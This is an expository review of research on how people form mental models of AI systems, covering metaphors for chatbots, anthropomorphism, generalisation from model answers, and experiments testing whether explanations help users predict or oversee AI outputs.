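People who open a chatbot usually bring their own analogy for it. They may think of the chatbot as a person, a search engine or a tool, and they expect it to behave like one.

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like..." and give a reason. They collected 11,790 valid answers between May 2023 and August 2024 and sorted most of them into 20 groups. Tools and brains were the most common comparisons (10% each), followed by search engines (9%), assistants (8%) and robots (8%). Only 2% of the answers compared AI to a friend, and 0.5% to a thief.

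Users who think of a chatbot as a search engine may assume that every answer comes from an existing page, while those who think of it as a calculator may expect the same question to get the same answer every time. Either assumption can be wrong, because the language model behind a chatbot generates new text for each reply.

People's metaphors became more human over the period. Cheng and colleagues used a program to judge whether "he" or "she" would fit a metaphor better than "it", and found that the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34%. Comparisons to teachers, friends and assistants became more common, while comparisons to computers and search engines became less common. The metaphors also came to imply 41% more warmth but 8% less competence.

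People asked for a metaphor will supply one, whether or not they reason from it. Gentner and Gentner faced the same problem with electricity, because people who say current "flows" may not reason about it as a liquid. Experiments in which people predict what a system will do provide better evidence of how they reason about it.

### What follows from "it is like a person"

*Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* (2024) quotes the psychologist Nicholas Epley and colleagues, who called knowledge about humans a "readily accessible base for induction" about unknown agents. *LLMorphism* (2026) suggests that people treat a chatbot's fluent replies as a sign of a mind because, until recently, only people could produce open-ended, meaningful language. A chatbot's competence seems to matter less to how human it appears. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*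 (2026), 115 people had more than 2,000 conversations with language models. They trusted the more competent models more and found them more useful, but did not see them as more human.

The comparison with a person supports many candidate inferences, and some are much safer than others:

| What users expect | Why they expect it of a person | Does it hold for a chatbot? |
|---|---|---|
| It will understand "now make that shorter". | People remember what they have just said. | Usually |
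| If it can solve hard problems, it can solve easy ones. | Both take the same skill, and people learn the easy ones first. | Not reliably |
| If it can solve a problem, it can solve the same problem with a detail changed. | People who know a method can repeat it. | Not reliably |
| If it sounds sure, it knows. | People who are unsure often hesitate. | Not reliably |

According to structure-mapping theory, people carry over these expectations because each belongs to a connected system. Skill causes success on both easy and hard problems, and knowledge causes confidence. But hardly anyone expects a chatbot to get tired or hungry, as people do. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 470 people rate how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities, on a scale from 1 to 7. Cognitive capacities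 averaged 4.60, emotional ones 1.75 and physiological ones 1.12. People apparently reject the inferences they know to be false of computers, but few know enough about language models to reject the one about easy and hard problems.

Users expect an AI system to remember what they said earlier in a conversation, as a person would. This expectation usually holds, but for a different reason. Fabes, Martin and colleagues (2026) explain in *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* that the model itself keeps nothing from one message to the next. The surrounding system feeds the earlier conversation back in with each new message, so users can talk to the AI as if it remembers until the system leaves out part of that conversation.

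People are often too sure of themselves, so even their confidence is a poor guide to what they know. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that current language models' stated confidence was also higher than their accuracy on average. They were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) tested how readers interpret models' explanations. Readers generally overestimated the answers' accuracy, although the models' own confidence scores matched it much better. The models' ordinary wording evidently did not convey how likely the answers were to be right.

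### From one answer to the next

The most detailed study of how people generalise about language models is by Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 tasks in subjects such as mathematics, law and literature.

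Most random pairs of questions changed nobody's estimate. To find pairs that did, the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to predict when people would change their minds. It learned to do this fairly well, so people must generalise in consistent ways. By its estimate, a wrong answer had a 46% chance of changing someone's mind about another question, and a right answer a 32% chance. For example, a right answer to a simple question about colours should hardly affect people's expectations about chemistry, but a wrong one should lower them, as happens when people judge one another.

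Vafa and colleagues use an invented example to show how such reasoning can make a better model less useful. One model can do only arithmetic, and its user gives it only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the easier single-variable kind. After seeing it solve a hard problem, its user gives it all kinds of math problems and gets wrong answers that the first user avoids.

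To look for this effect in eight real models from 2023, the researchers scored how well people's beliefs matched each model's answers:

score for one question = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it does not, and b is the person's belief, from 0 to 1, that it will. The number α sets how much wrong answers count. The researchers added up the scores and divided by the highest possible total. Each α corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when their confidence is above α ÷ (1 + α), which is 50% for an α of 1 and 99% for an α of 99.

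| Confidence the user requires | 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (a small model) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 scored best for the least cautious users and worst for the most cautious. Vafa and colleagues conclude that people become overconfident about the most capable models, so these models can do worse where mistakes have serious consequences.

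The second conclusion is stronger than the numbers support. When α is 99, the score depends almost entirely on how doubtful people were about the questions the model got wrong. By this measure, people gave both GPT-4 and Alpaca a little over a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly. The difference between them is tiny, and it doesn't account for GPT-4 getting fewer questions wrong. The beliefs were also BERT's estimates for 500 sampled pairs of questions, and nobody gave a model any work.

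The individual failures are more persuasive. When Llama-2 correctly worked out where Claire was playing after some football players swapped positions, people became more confident that it could do the same for Alice, but it couldn't. Models have improved a lot since 2023, so the ranking is out of date, but how people generalise has probably changed less.

### Easy for people, hard for the machine

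Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people expect AI to find the same problems difficult as they do. They gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT got 82% right and people 67%, but the problems that people found hard were no harder for ChatGPT. Participants who predicted its answers still expected it to do worse on those problems. As problems got harder, their predictions for ChatGPT fell about half as steeply as predictions for a person did, so they only partly carried over the human pattern. They also lost more faith in ChatGPT when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one.

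The mistake can last. In another experiment, participants assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to either people or the AI, and learned each time whether the answer was right. People got 78% of the easy problems right and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI got 66% of each. The best policy was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI, which would get 72% right overall, compared with 66% for giving everything to the AI.

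One group of 59 participants worked with an AI that had a name, typed out its answers and was described in the active voice. When they had to settle on a policy, 34% gave the AI every problem and 55% chose the best split. Another 58 worked with a "black box" that the researchers described in neutral terms. In this group, 15% gave it every problem and 73% chose the best split. The groups were small, but the result fits the idea that comparing the AI to a human kept people from believing what they saw, because they assumed that an AI much better at hard problems had to be better at easy ones too.

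The same reasoning can make people reject a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. The wrong answers were all equally useless, but some were more understandable than others. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice about where to install one and advice about baby food are both useless, but only the baby food advice seems absurd. After seeing understandable mistakes, 49% of parents chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 39% after seeing absurd ones. Dewey was generally accurate, so its absurd mistakes were weaker evidence about its other answers than similar mistakes by a person would have been about theirs.

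People also expect AI to share their preferences. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a person's behalf in various decision problems. Their average predictions were closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that even researchers who see a language model give human-like answers in one experiment may expect it to do so in related ones. It cites a review of 53 studies, only one of which had compared a model's predictions with people's on new scenarios.

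### Changing the metaphor

If users reason from a comparison, a designer might help them by suggesting a different one. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) had people plan a trip with what they believed was a chatbot but was actually a trained customer-support worker. The worker did not know how the researchers had described the "bot" to each participant. Some descriptions suggested high competence ("trained professional travel assistant" or "shrewd travel executive") and others low competence ("toddler" or "inexperienced teenager").

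| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | Low competence | High competence |
|---|---|---|
| Expected usability | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability after the conversation | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Willingness to go on using it | 4.25 | 3.42 |
| Interest in trying it (80 other people, who had not used it) | 1.50 | 2.95 |

The metaphors that attracted people to a service also led to disappointment later. Khadpe and colleagues attribute this to contrast, with people judging the same service by how far it exceeded or fell short of their expectations. They suggest presenting the service as competent at first and lowering expectations once the conversation begins.

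This advice is useful for marketing, but nobody in the experiment had to predict what the system would do. The system described as a "toddler" was actually a competent adult, so the least accurate comparison got some of the best ratings. A designer who chose metaphors by user satisfaction could easily choose a misleading one.

Chen and colleagues came closer to testing understanding. Participants watched either no video or a short one that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The companion video raised the average rating for mental capacities to 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups, and the increase extended to capacities the video had not mentioned. The machine and tool videos did not lower the ratings.

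Nine months later, another 604 people watched the same videos or none, then answered factual questions with the help of an invented system called Theta. Every group agreed with Theta about 75% of the time. The groups differed when Theta contradicted itself, for example by saying that people can dive at a sunken city where diving is banned. People who had seen the machine video agreed with 57% of these answers, compared with 62% across all groups. But they agreed with 87% of Theta's consistent answers, half of which were wrong.

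### Teams, feelings and companions

Users make other human comparisons when they work with agents, which carry out tasks on their behalf. Naik, Toombs and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters*, interviewed 13 Microsoft developers who worked with several agents at once. The developers thought of the agents as a team, with roles such as assistant and reviewer. A human reviewer is useful partly because they know things the author does not, but if two agents run on the same language model, the reviewer may well miss whatever the author missed. The developers reported that errors spread from agent to agent and that agents got stuck in unproductive loops.

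Thirteen developers at one company cannot represent ordinary users, who probably know less about how agents work. Sanchez and colleagues point out that agents now act across files, applications and the web. Users see little of this activity, so they have few chances to notice when their picture of it is wrong.

People may also infer one human quality from another. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 2,702 people read about an AI that was autonomous (able to govern itself), sentient (able to feel), both or neither. Sentience did more to make people attribute a mind to the AI and care morally about AI, while autonomy did more to make AI seem threatening. People who read that the AI was sentient also tended to think it autonomous, and this effect was stronger than the reverse. People usually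 have both qualities, but an AI agent can book flights without having feelings, and a chatbot that expresses feelings may have little independence. The participants were reacting to written descriptions, and people may react differently to a system they use every day.

Users find the human comparison hardest to resist with companion chatbots, which are designed for a continuing emotional relationship. Fabes and colleagues argue that users are right to notice that a companion adapts to them but wrong about how. A friendship changes both friends, whereas a companion adapts through text stored in files that somebody can edit or delete, while the underlying model stays the same. A separate program prompts the model to write a good-morning message at a set time, but the user who receives it may conclude that the companion has been thinking of them. The paper describes the technology and contains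 no experiment, so it does not establish how many users make this mistake.

### Replace the comparison or mark its failures

Some educators want to get rid of the human comparison. The Raspberry Pi Foundation (2025), a charity that promotes computing education, advises teachers to replace words such as "listens", "understands" and "creates" with "records", "analyses" and "generates". The black-box experiment supports this approach, and the machine video supports it more weakly.

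However, "black box" only stopped people from reasoning wrongly. It gave them nothing to reason from, but they then had 60 rounds of feedback to learn what the AI was good at. Someone using a chatbot for the first time hasn't had that feedback, and they can't tell from "It analyses your text" whether they can ask a follow-up question or need to use special commands.

The opposing view is that comparing a chatbot to a person predicts its replies well enough to be worth keeping, as long as designers point out where the comparison fails. Users already make this comparison, and it lets them ask for things in ordinary language without training. Popowski and colleagues' participants could predict even a complex algorithm when its judgments of posts matched their own. Knowledge of people can also prevent hasty conclusions, not only cause them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that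 a child may fail a psychological test because she misunderstands the wording, and that a language model may fail because of the question's format. In both cases it makes sense to ask again in a different way.

Developers may also be able to change the system instead of the user. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *New research highlights the psychology and policy of AI and algorithms* suggests that they could train chatbots to avoid the mistakes that damage trust most, as well as to give more good answers. This would help people who give up on a good system after one absurd reply. But absurd mistakes are also the easiest to spot. If only plausible ones remain, users will trust the system more and have less warning that it can be wrong.

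The case for comparing a chatbot to a person is stronger when explaining how to talk to it than when explaining when to believe it. A lender with a chatbot on its website could therefore write: "Ask your question as you would ask our staff. Unlike them, the chatbot may explain our rule correctly and then get your sum wrong, and it will sound just as sure." None of these experiments tested such a warning. To find out whether it works better than calling the chatbot a machine, the lender could show each version to different applicants and have them predict which questions the chatbot will answer correctly. The test should include easy sums that the chatbot gets wrong, because that is where the comparison with a person fails.

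## Whether explanations help people predict an AI system

A lender can find out what applicants have learned from an explanation by asking them to predict the classifier's decisions. Researchers use the term simulatability for how well a person can predict a system's output on inputs they have not seen. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) used two tests of simulatability that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed in 2017.

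In forward simulation, a person sees a new input and predicts the output. The lender might ask for a prediction about someone with an income of 50 and a debt of 30, who scores 35 and gets the loan. In counterfactual simulation, the person first sees an input with its output, then predicts what the system would do if the input changed. The refused applicant has an income of 40 and a debt of 30. If only the income rose to 46, the score would be 31 and the classifier would approve the loan, but an applicant who believes the classifier refuses anyone with a debt above 20 would predict another refusal.

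### Measuring the benefit of an explanation

A high score on either test does not show that the explanation helped, because people might have predicted just as well without it. The researcher needs to know the gain:

gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations

Suppose applicants predict 65% of decisions correctly after seeing some past cases, and 90% after seeing the same cases and the rule. The rule then improves their accuracy by 25 percentage points.

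A careless test can make an explanation look better than it is. LIME's output includes the system's predicted probability, so people who can see that output while predicting the system's answer can read the answer off it. If the system is nearly always right, people can also predict its answers by solving the problems themselves, as the workers who tested Proto-lm may have done.

Asking people to rate an explanation is much easier than testing their understanding. *Measures for explainable AI* offers a satisfaction scale of seven statements, such as "This explanation of how the [software] works has sufficient detail", which users rate from 1 to 5. It also has a similar checklist for researchers who did not build the system to judge the explanation in advance. Neither measures whether the user understands the system correctly, and the paper warns that people may be satisfied when their understanding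 is patchy or wrong. Its trust scale includes an item on whether the tool's outputs are "very predictable", which measures how predictable they seem to the user.

The paper recommends assessing mental models by asking people for predictions, along with their confidence and reasons. It advises researchers to use at least two methods because the results may not agree. In one earlier study, people who drew better diagrams of a system were not better at predicting its behavior. In another, people controlled a simulated factory well even though their understanding was limited or even incorrect. In-depth methods are time-consuming, so the paper suggests using them with 10 to 12 participants. If the participants with better mental models also perform better, later studies can measure performance alone.

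### Five methods and two kinds of data

Hase and Bansal designed their experiment to isolate the gain from explanations. They used neural networks that either judged whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative, or predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The participants were undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The results come from 39 tests, including second tests that some students took with different data and a different kind of explanation.

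In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the network's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same new cases again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted what the network would do with altered inputs, first without explanations of the original outputs and then with them. The network was wrong in half of the cases, so students could not do well just by judging the reviews themselves.

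Two of the methods, LIME and Anchor, already existed. Anchor gives a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the output will very probably stay the same. The prototype method shows a similar training example, and the decision boundary method shows a series of edits that would reverse the output. The composite method combines all four. The table gives the gain in percentage points, first by kind of data and then by kind of test:

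| Method | Film reviews | Incomes | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 | **11.3** | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Anchor | 1.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Prototype | 3.7 | 1.7 | −2.6 | **9.5** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | 5.3 | −0.9 | 2.5 |
| Composite | 3.8 | 0.3 | −2.1 | 7.4 |

Only the two gains in bold were statistically significant. With 20 comparisons, chance alone would produce about one significant result, so both need confirmation. But most estimates have a margin of error of 8 to 11 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful gain. Students also saw everything twice, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

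One of the film reviews shows how a correct explanation can fail to help. The network rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. The altered version called the film "teary" and replaced "rich with human events" with "vibrant with devoid events", which made the output negative. Anchor explained the original output by the word "bittersweet". The altered sentence didn't contain that word, so the explanation no longer applied and didn't help students predict the new output. After students had seen some kind of explanation, only 7 of 13 answers were right. A loan applicant given the rule "at an income of 40, we refuse any debt above 20" would have the same problem after a pay rise.

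Students also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". On the income task, LIME had both the highest rating (5.4) and the largest gain in accuracy, but the composite method had the second-highest rating (5.1) and almost no gain. Ratings of individual explanations did not predict whether students would get the answer right. On the income task, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.6 and 5.3 points.

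Other research is more favourable. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 user studies. According to the summary in *AIDE* (2024), saliency maps, counterfactual explanations and feature attributions have all improved measured understanding, while results are mixed on whether transparent models are easier to understand than black boxes. Paterakis and colleagues are more cautious about the same review, stressing that results are often inconsistent across measures such as trust, understanding and performance. The meta-analysis that Guo and colleagues cite does not show whether explanations help people predict an AI system, because it measured the quality of people's decisions instead of their predictions.

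Some of the disagreement probably comes from how the tests were designed. Hase and Bansal point out that three earlier studies had people predict outputs for the same cases that the explanations described. According to *AIDE*, how much people understand also depends on the kind of data, the choice of task and whether they can interact with the system.

### Predicting an output and changing it

The choice of task made a large difference in *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021), which asked 173 people to work with a system that classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People are right only about 60% of the time on this task, while the systems were right almost 90% of the time, so participants could not rely much on their own judgement to predict the outputs.

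Some participants worked with a linear model, which adds up a weight for each word, and others with a classifier based on BERT. For each review, participants guessed the output and then tried to make the system less confident by editing the text without changing what it conveyed about the stay. For instance, they could replace "My husband and I" with "We". They saw the effect of each edit immediately. In the training rounds, most groups also saw the most important words highlighted. A test round without highlighting followed every two training rounds.

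One group with BERT saw highlighting based on a linear model that the researchers had trained to imitate BERT. Another group saw the same highlighting, plus the 20 words that the linear model associated most strongly with genuine reviews and the 20 it associated most strongly with fake ones.

| System and explanation | Outputs predicted correctly | Fall in confidence, test rounds (points) | Outputs reversed, test rounds |
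|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, none | 53.1% | 5.9 | 15.0% |
| Linear, word weights | 54.5% | 8.9 | 16.0% |
| BERT, none | 57.1% | 9.2 | 12.4% |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 | 7.7% |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 | 13.6% |
| BERT, weights from the imitation | 60.5% | 14.9 | 21.3% |
| BERT, weights and word lists | 55.7% | 23.6 | 31.6% |

No explanation significantly improved people's predictions, even for the linear model, which many researchers consider easy to interpret. The averages include predictions from early in the session, when people had seen few explanations, so they may hide some learning. But by the end, participants had seen the outputs for about 225 different texts through their edits, and they still predicted little better than chance.

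Together, the weights from the imitation and the word lists more than doubled the share of BERT's outputs that people could reverse. The weights for the linear model may also have helped, but the evidence is borderline because the paper reports the result as significant at the 5% level in the text and only at the 10% level in a table. LIME and integrated gradients, another form of feature attribution, had no clear benefit after the highlighting was removed.

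Arora and colleagues suggest that people can learn a few associations between words and outputs without learning how the system combines them. Predicting the output for a review requires weighing all its words against each other, but a person can push the output towards "genuine" by remembering a few words that count towards it. Likewise, a loan applicant may know that paying off debt will help without being able to tell whether they already qualify. An explanation that teaches them this is useful, even though it would fail a test of whether people can predict the system's outputs.

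People also find it harder to predict a model's output when the model has more inputs. Arora and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment in which Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to predict the outputs of models that estimated property prices. People could do this for a linear model with two features but not for one with eight. They could not correct either model's mistakes, just as a loan officer who can work out every applicant's score in her head does not know who will repay.

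Counterfactual simulation would also suit chatbots that explain their own answers, which neither experiment covered. A user could ask a chatbot whether someone should get a loan and why, change the applicant's debt, and predict the new answer. If the chatbot attributes its answer to the debt but gives the same answer whatever the debt is, people who believe the explanation will predict wrongly. People will also predict wrongly if they misread a true explanation, so the researcher would have to check separately whether the explanation was true.

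### When more explanation gets in the way

Several explanations give people more to reason from but also more to read. In *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) tested both effects with 124 students who had not studied AI. The students watched a program control a tank in a simple war game, where it made 14 decisions about what to attack. Before each decision, they predicted the program's choice. Then they saw what it did, and three of the four groups also saw an explanation.

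One group received saliency maps of the battlefield, which showed the objects that had most influenced the program. Another received bars showing how many points the program predicted it would gain or lose from events such as damage to an enemy fort or a friendly city. A third group received both, and the fourth received neither.

At the end, the students described how the program worked. Those who had received both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than those who had received neither. The scoring may account for part of this difference, because a quarter of the basic marks were for saying that the program tried to maximise its score. Of the 46 people who said so, 36 had seen the bars, which were all about points. But people also learned less obvious things from the bars. All eight people who noticed that the program gave too much weight to the risk of losing points for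 harming its own side had seen them.

The benefit did not consistently carry over to predictions. At three of the 14 decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with none did best. At one of these, a student without explanations correctly predicted that the tank would attack the enemy with the lowest health. A student with both explanations predicted wrongly after trying to account for the tank's own health, who was friend or enemy, and the enemies' health. People who had seen the bars also found the task significantly more mentally demanding than people who had seen only the maps.

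The bars helped at other decisions. The program ignored enemy tanks unless there was nothing else to attack, which surprised most people. At all three decisions involving an enemy tank, both groups with bars predicted better than both groups without them. Anderson and colleagues note that these differences would have canceled out in an average over all the decisions.

In 2025, Hamid, Dodge and colleagues, in *Loss in Value*, used a finer measure to look for such differences. They had 69 people predict 17 moves by a program that played a larger version of tic-tac-toe. The program gave each possible move a score, which was its estimated chance of winning minus its chance of losing. The researchers measured how wrong a prediction was as follows:

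error = |score of the program's move − score of the predicted move|

Suppose the program chooses a move with a score of 50. Someone who predicted a move with a score of 48 has an error of 2, while someone who predicted a move with a score of −30 has an error of 80. If the researchers had only marked answers right or wrong, both people would have scored zero.

Participants saw either the original explanations or a revised version. Marking predictions right or wrong showed a noticeable difference between the versions for only one of the 17 moves, but the new measure showed a difference for six. The revised version listed the five moves that the program had rated highest on its previous turn. For three of the six moves, the game was still following the same course, and a move from the list was a good guess. For the other three, the opponent had just changed the situation, so the list was out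 of date, but people who had seen it still chose moves from it significantly more often than the other group did. More than a third of the people who saw the list praised it in their comments.

Everyone in this study received some kind of explanation, so it cannot show whether either version was better than none. It does show that the same explanation can improve one prediction and worsen the next. A lender that sends applicants a list of recently approved loans could likewise mislead them if it then changed its rule.

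### What users already know

How much an explanation helps may depend on the reader. Hamid and colleagues asked participants about their approach to technology. Some were wary of risk, less confident than their peers, or inclined to gather all the information before acting. At one move, people with mostly these traits predicted worse with the revised explanations, while the others did well with either version. At another, only the people with these traits benefited. These results are best treated as hypotheses, because the researchers divided groups of about 35 people further and compared them on individual moves.

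Skill in a foreign language provides a clearer example. In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) studied whether people could tell where a system had made mistakes in translating spoken French into English. For many users of translation apps, predicting errors is more important than predicting the exact words, because they need to know when to get a second opinion.

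The 45 participants worked through 16 passages. For each sentence, they could accept the machine's translation or ask for a professional one. A separate program then used the resulting text to answer a question about the passage. The researchers had chosen questions that this program answered correctly when the translation was good. Participants earned up to 12 points for a correct answer, with a deduction for each professional translation, and lost 6 points for a wrong one. To score well, they had to find the harmful mistakes without having everything retranslated.

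A third of the participants had no explanation. Another third saw a transcript of what the system had heard, and the rest saw marks on probable errors in the translation. The table shows their average final scores:

| | Basic French | Intermediate | Fluent | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 39.6 | 30.0 | 71.0 | 46.9 |
| Transcript | 34.0 | 56.7 | 54.2 | 49.8 |
| Error marks | 41.8 | 34.1 | 43.0 | 38.5 |

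The transcripts appear to have helped people with intermediate French a great deal, presumably because they could compare the written French with the recording and spot the system's transcription errors. People with basic French could not make much use of a French text. Fluent speakers scored lower with transcripts than without, perhaps because they read instead of listening carefully. But each combination of skill and explanation had only four to seven people, so one or two unusual participants could have changed any of these averages.

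People gave the most correct answers with error marks (70.0%, compared with 68.0% with transcripts and 64.6% with no explanation), but they also got the lowest scores. They tended to send every marked sentence to the professional, whether or not the error mattered. The researchers also produced the marks using correct English translations, which a real user would not have. Marks in an actual app would probably be less reliable, and people who followed them so readily would miss more of the errors the app failed to mark.

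Users also learn from their first experiences with a system. *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2022) describes a study in which students used a tool that searched 30 cooking videos for activities such as cutting a carrot. They used it to check whether kitchen staff had followed rules such as "Carrots are only cut on rectangular cutting boards". The system recognised some things well, including carrots, and others badly, including pineapples. Some students began with rules that showed its strengths and others with rules that showed its weaknesses. About half of each group also saw explanations, which included the relevant parts of each video and what the system had detected there.

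The 110 students included in the results all worked with the same rules. Those who saw the system's strengths first had a better picture of those strengths but made significantly more mistakes about whether the staff had followed the rules, apparently because they relied on the system too much. Those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer mistakes but underestimated how well the system recognised the things it was good at.

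The explanations did not correct either bias. When students predicted whether the system would match a video frame to a search, they were right 59.9% of the time with explanations and 60.1% without, where guessing would give 50%. However, the explanations made them more confident in these predictions.

A lender that wants loan officers to check its classifier could consider which cases they see first in training. If the first twenty are all easy, the officers may stop checking before they meet a hard one. Nourani and colleagues suggest starting mainly with the system's strengths but including some errors and explaining why they happened, though they did not test this mixture.

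### Learning by making predictions

People would plausibly learn more if they had to predict each output before seeing it, since a wrong prediction draws attention to a mistake in their mental model. *Measures for explainable AI* cites education research which found that people learn better when they explain things to themselves. The experiments with AI systems only partly support this idea.

Han and colleagues found that people with intermediate or fluent French scored better as they went through the passages. They learned to notice translations that sounded unnatural or incomplete, and errors caused by noise or similar-sounding words. They had more trouble learning that the system was worse at sports than at science, perhaps because nothing on the screen named the topic. People with basic French did not improve in the same way, and tended to send more sentences to a professional as a precaution.

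In the tank game, people predicted all 14 decisions and saw the result each time, but there was no evidence that any group improved. People who predicted whether the system would call a hotel review fake had even more feedback and still predicted poorly. With the SafeLimit app, practice helped with categories such as sex but not with numbers such as weight.

People seem to learn from making predictions when the feedback points to something they can recognise next time, such as a clumsy sentence. They learn much less when the output depends on many small influences or on a balance between several numbers. This pattern comes only from comparing different experiments, though. To isolate the effect of predicting, researchers would have to show two groups the same cases and explanations, and ask only one of them to predict the outputs.

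### Better understanding and worse oversight

Even an explanation that people understand may not help them catch errors. In the main experiment of *From Use to Oversight*, 48 people wrote a cover letter with an AI writing assistant. Half had first watched a four-minute video about how to use the assistant, and the other half a nine-minute video that also described how it worked. The longer video's description included how a language model generated suggestions and how the system filtered them. The researchers had the assistant insert a grammar or spelling mistake into two of every five suggestions.

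The second group did significantly better on questions about how the assistant worked and found it easier to use. But its letters contained significantly more errors in grammar, spelling and punctuation, although the researchers had expected this group to write better letters. Its members also accepted more of the faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they asked for suggestions, how much they edited them, or the quality of their letters in other respects.

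The researchers think that people who understood the assistant better may have trusted it too much. Language may also have played a part, since only 42% of the second group were native English speakers, compared with 67% of the first. The researchers found no significant effect of native language on how many faulty suggestions people accepted, but with 48 participants they could have missed one. The longer video may also have tired people more.

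Some explanations help people do their work. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), factory workers looked for defective products and radiologists looked for lesions in chest X-rays. Everyone saw the AI system's score for each image, and some also saw a heatmap of the regions behind the score. Those who saw the heatmap performed better. Workers who see where the system has found a defect can check that spot themselves, whether or not they could have predicted the score.

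The video about the writing assistant gave people nothing like this to check. Kieras found that knowledge of a device helps people only if they can use that knowledge to work out what to do. Knowing that a language model generates several suggestions and a filter removes some of them does not help anyone spot a misspelled word. A one-sentence warning that many of the suggestions contained mistakes would have been more relevant to the task.

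## Why people feel they understand more than they do

The explanations of the cooking-video tool made students more confident in their predictions but no more accurate. Psychologists had already observed similar overconfidence in people's understanding of everyday objects such as zippers and toilets. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named it the illusion of explanatory depth, the tendency of people to believe they understand how something works better than they do.

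*Understanding, fast and shallow* (2024) describes an experiment that tested how well people judge their own understanding. Participants learned to use a 1-to-7 scale with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood 48 things, such as a zipper or a can opener, and wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them worked. They then answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism and read an expert's explanation. They rated their understanding lower after trying to explain than before.

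People who lowered their ratings of their own understanding had good reason to. *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (Keil, 2010) reports that when people explain a cylinder lock, a flush toilet or a bicycle, they may come up with only one or two correct components.

People's ratings of their own understanding fell further for devices than for other kinds of knowledge. *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* (Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, 2011) reports that the drop was much smaller for facts, such as national capitals, and for stories, such as film plots, and that there was no drop for procedures, such as cooking pasta. If people overrated everything they knew, their ratings should have fallen for all of these. *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, a later University of Waterloo thesis, found the illusion for familiar film plots but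 also found none for procedures.

### What people mistake for understanding

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband et al., 2021) summarises four causes that Rozenblit and Keil proposed for why people overestimate their understanding. People remember what an object looks like and overestimate how much of it they could reconstruct from memory. They mistake being able to name its main parts for knowing what goes on inside them. They also can't easily tell when an explanation is complete, because explaining a zipper, unlike naming the capital of France, can always go a level deeper. Finally, people recall facts and follow procedures every day but seldom have to explain a mechanism from start to finish.

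Later researchers have added other causes. One is that people confuse what they know with what they could look up. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) predicts but does not show experimentally that this confusion will get worse as AI systems make answers easier to get, particularly if readers mistake a shallow answer for a deep one.

People may also be answering a different question from the one the researcher meant. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect their phone, not how short-range radio makes the connection. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) uses this example to argue that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts make it work.

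Silk-Eglit and Kurtz tested this idea on 83 students, who rated 15 objects and later explained two of them, a zipper and a hand-operated air pump. Some rated how well they understood each object in general, as in the original study. Others rated how well they understood each object's physical workings, and their ratings fell significantly less, by about 0.6 standard deviations. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz concluded that much of the illusion came from the wording of the first question.

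Questionnaires about AI systems have the same weakness. A loan officer who agrees that she "understands how the system works" may only mean that she knows where to enter an applicant's income and how to read the result.

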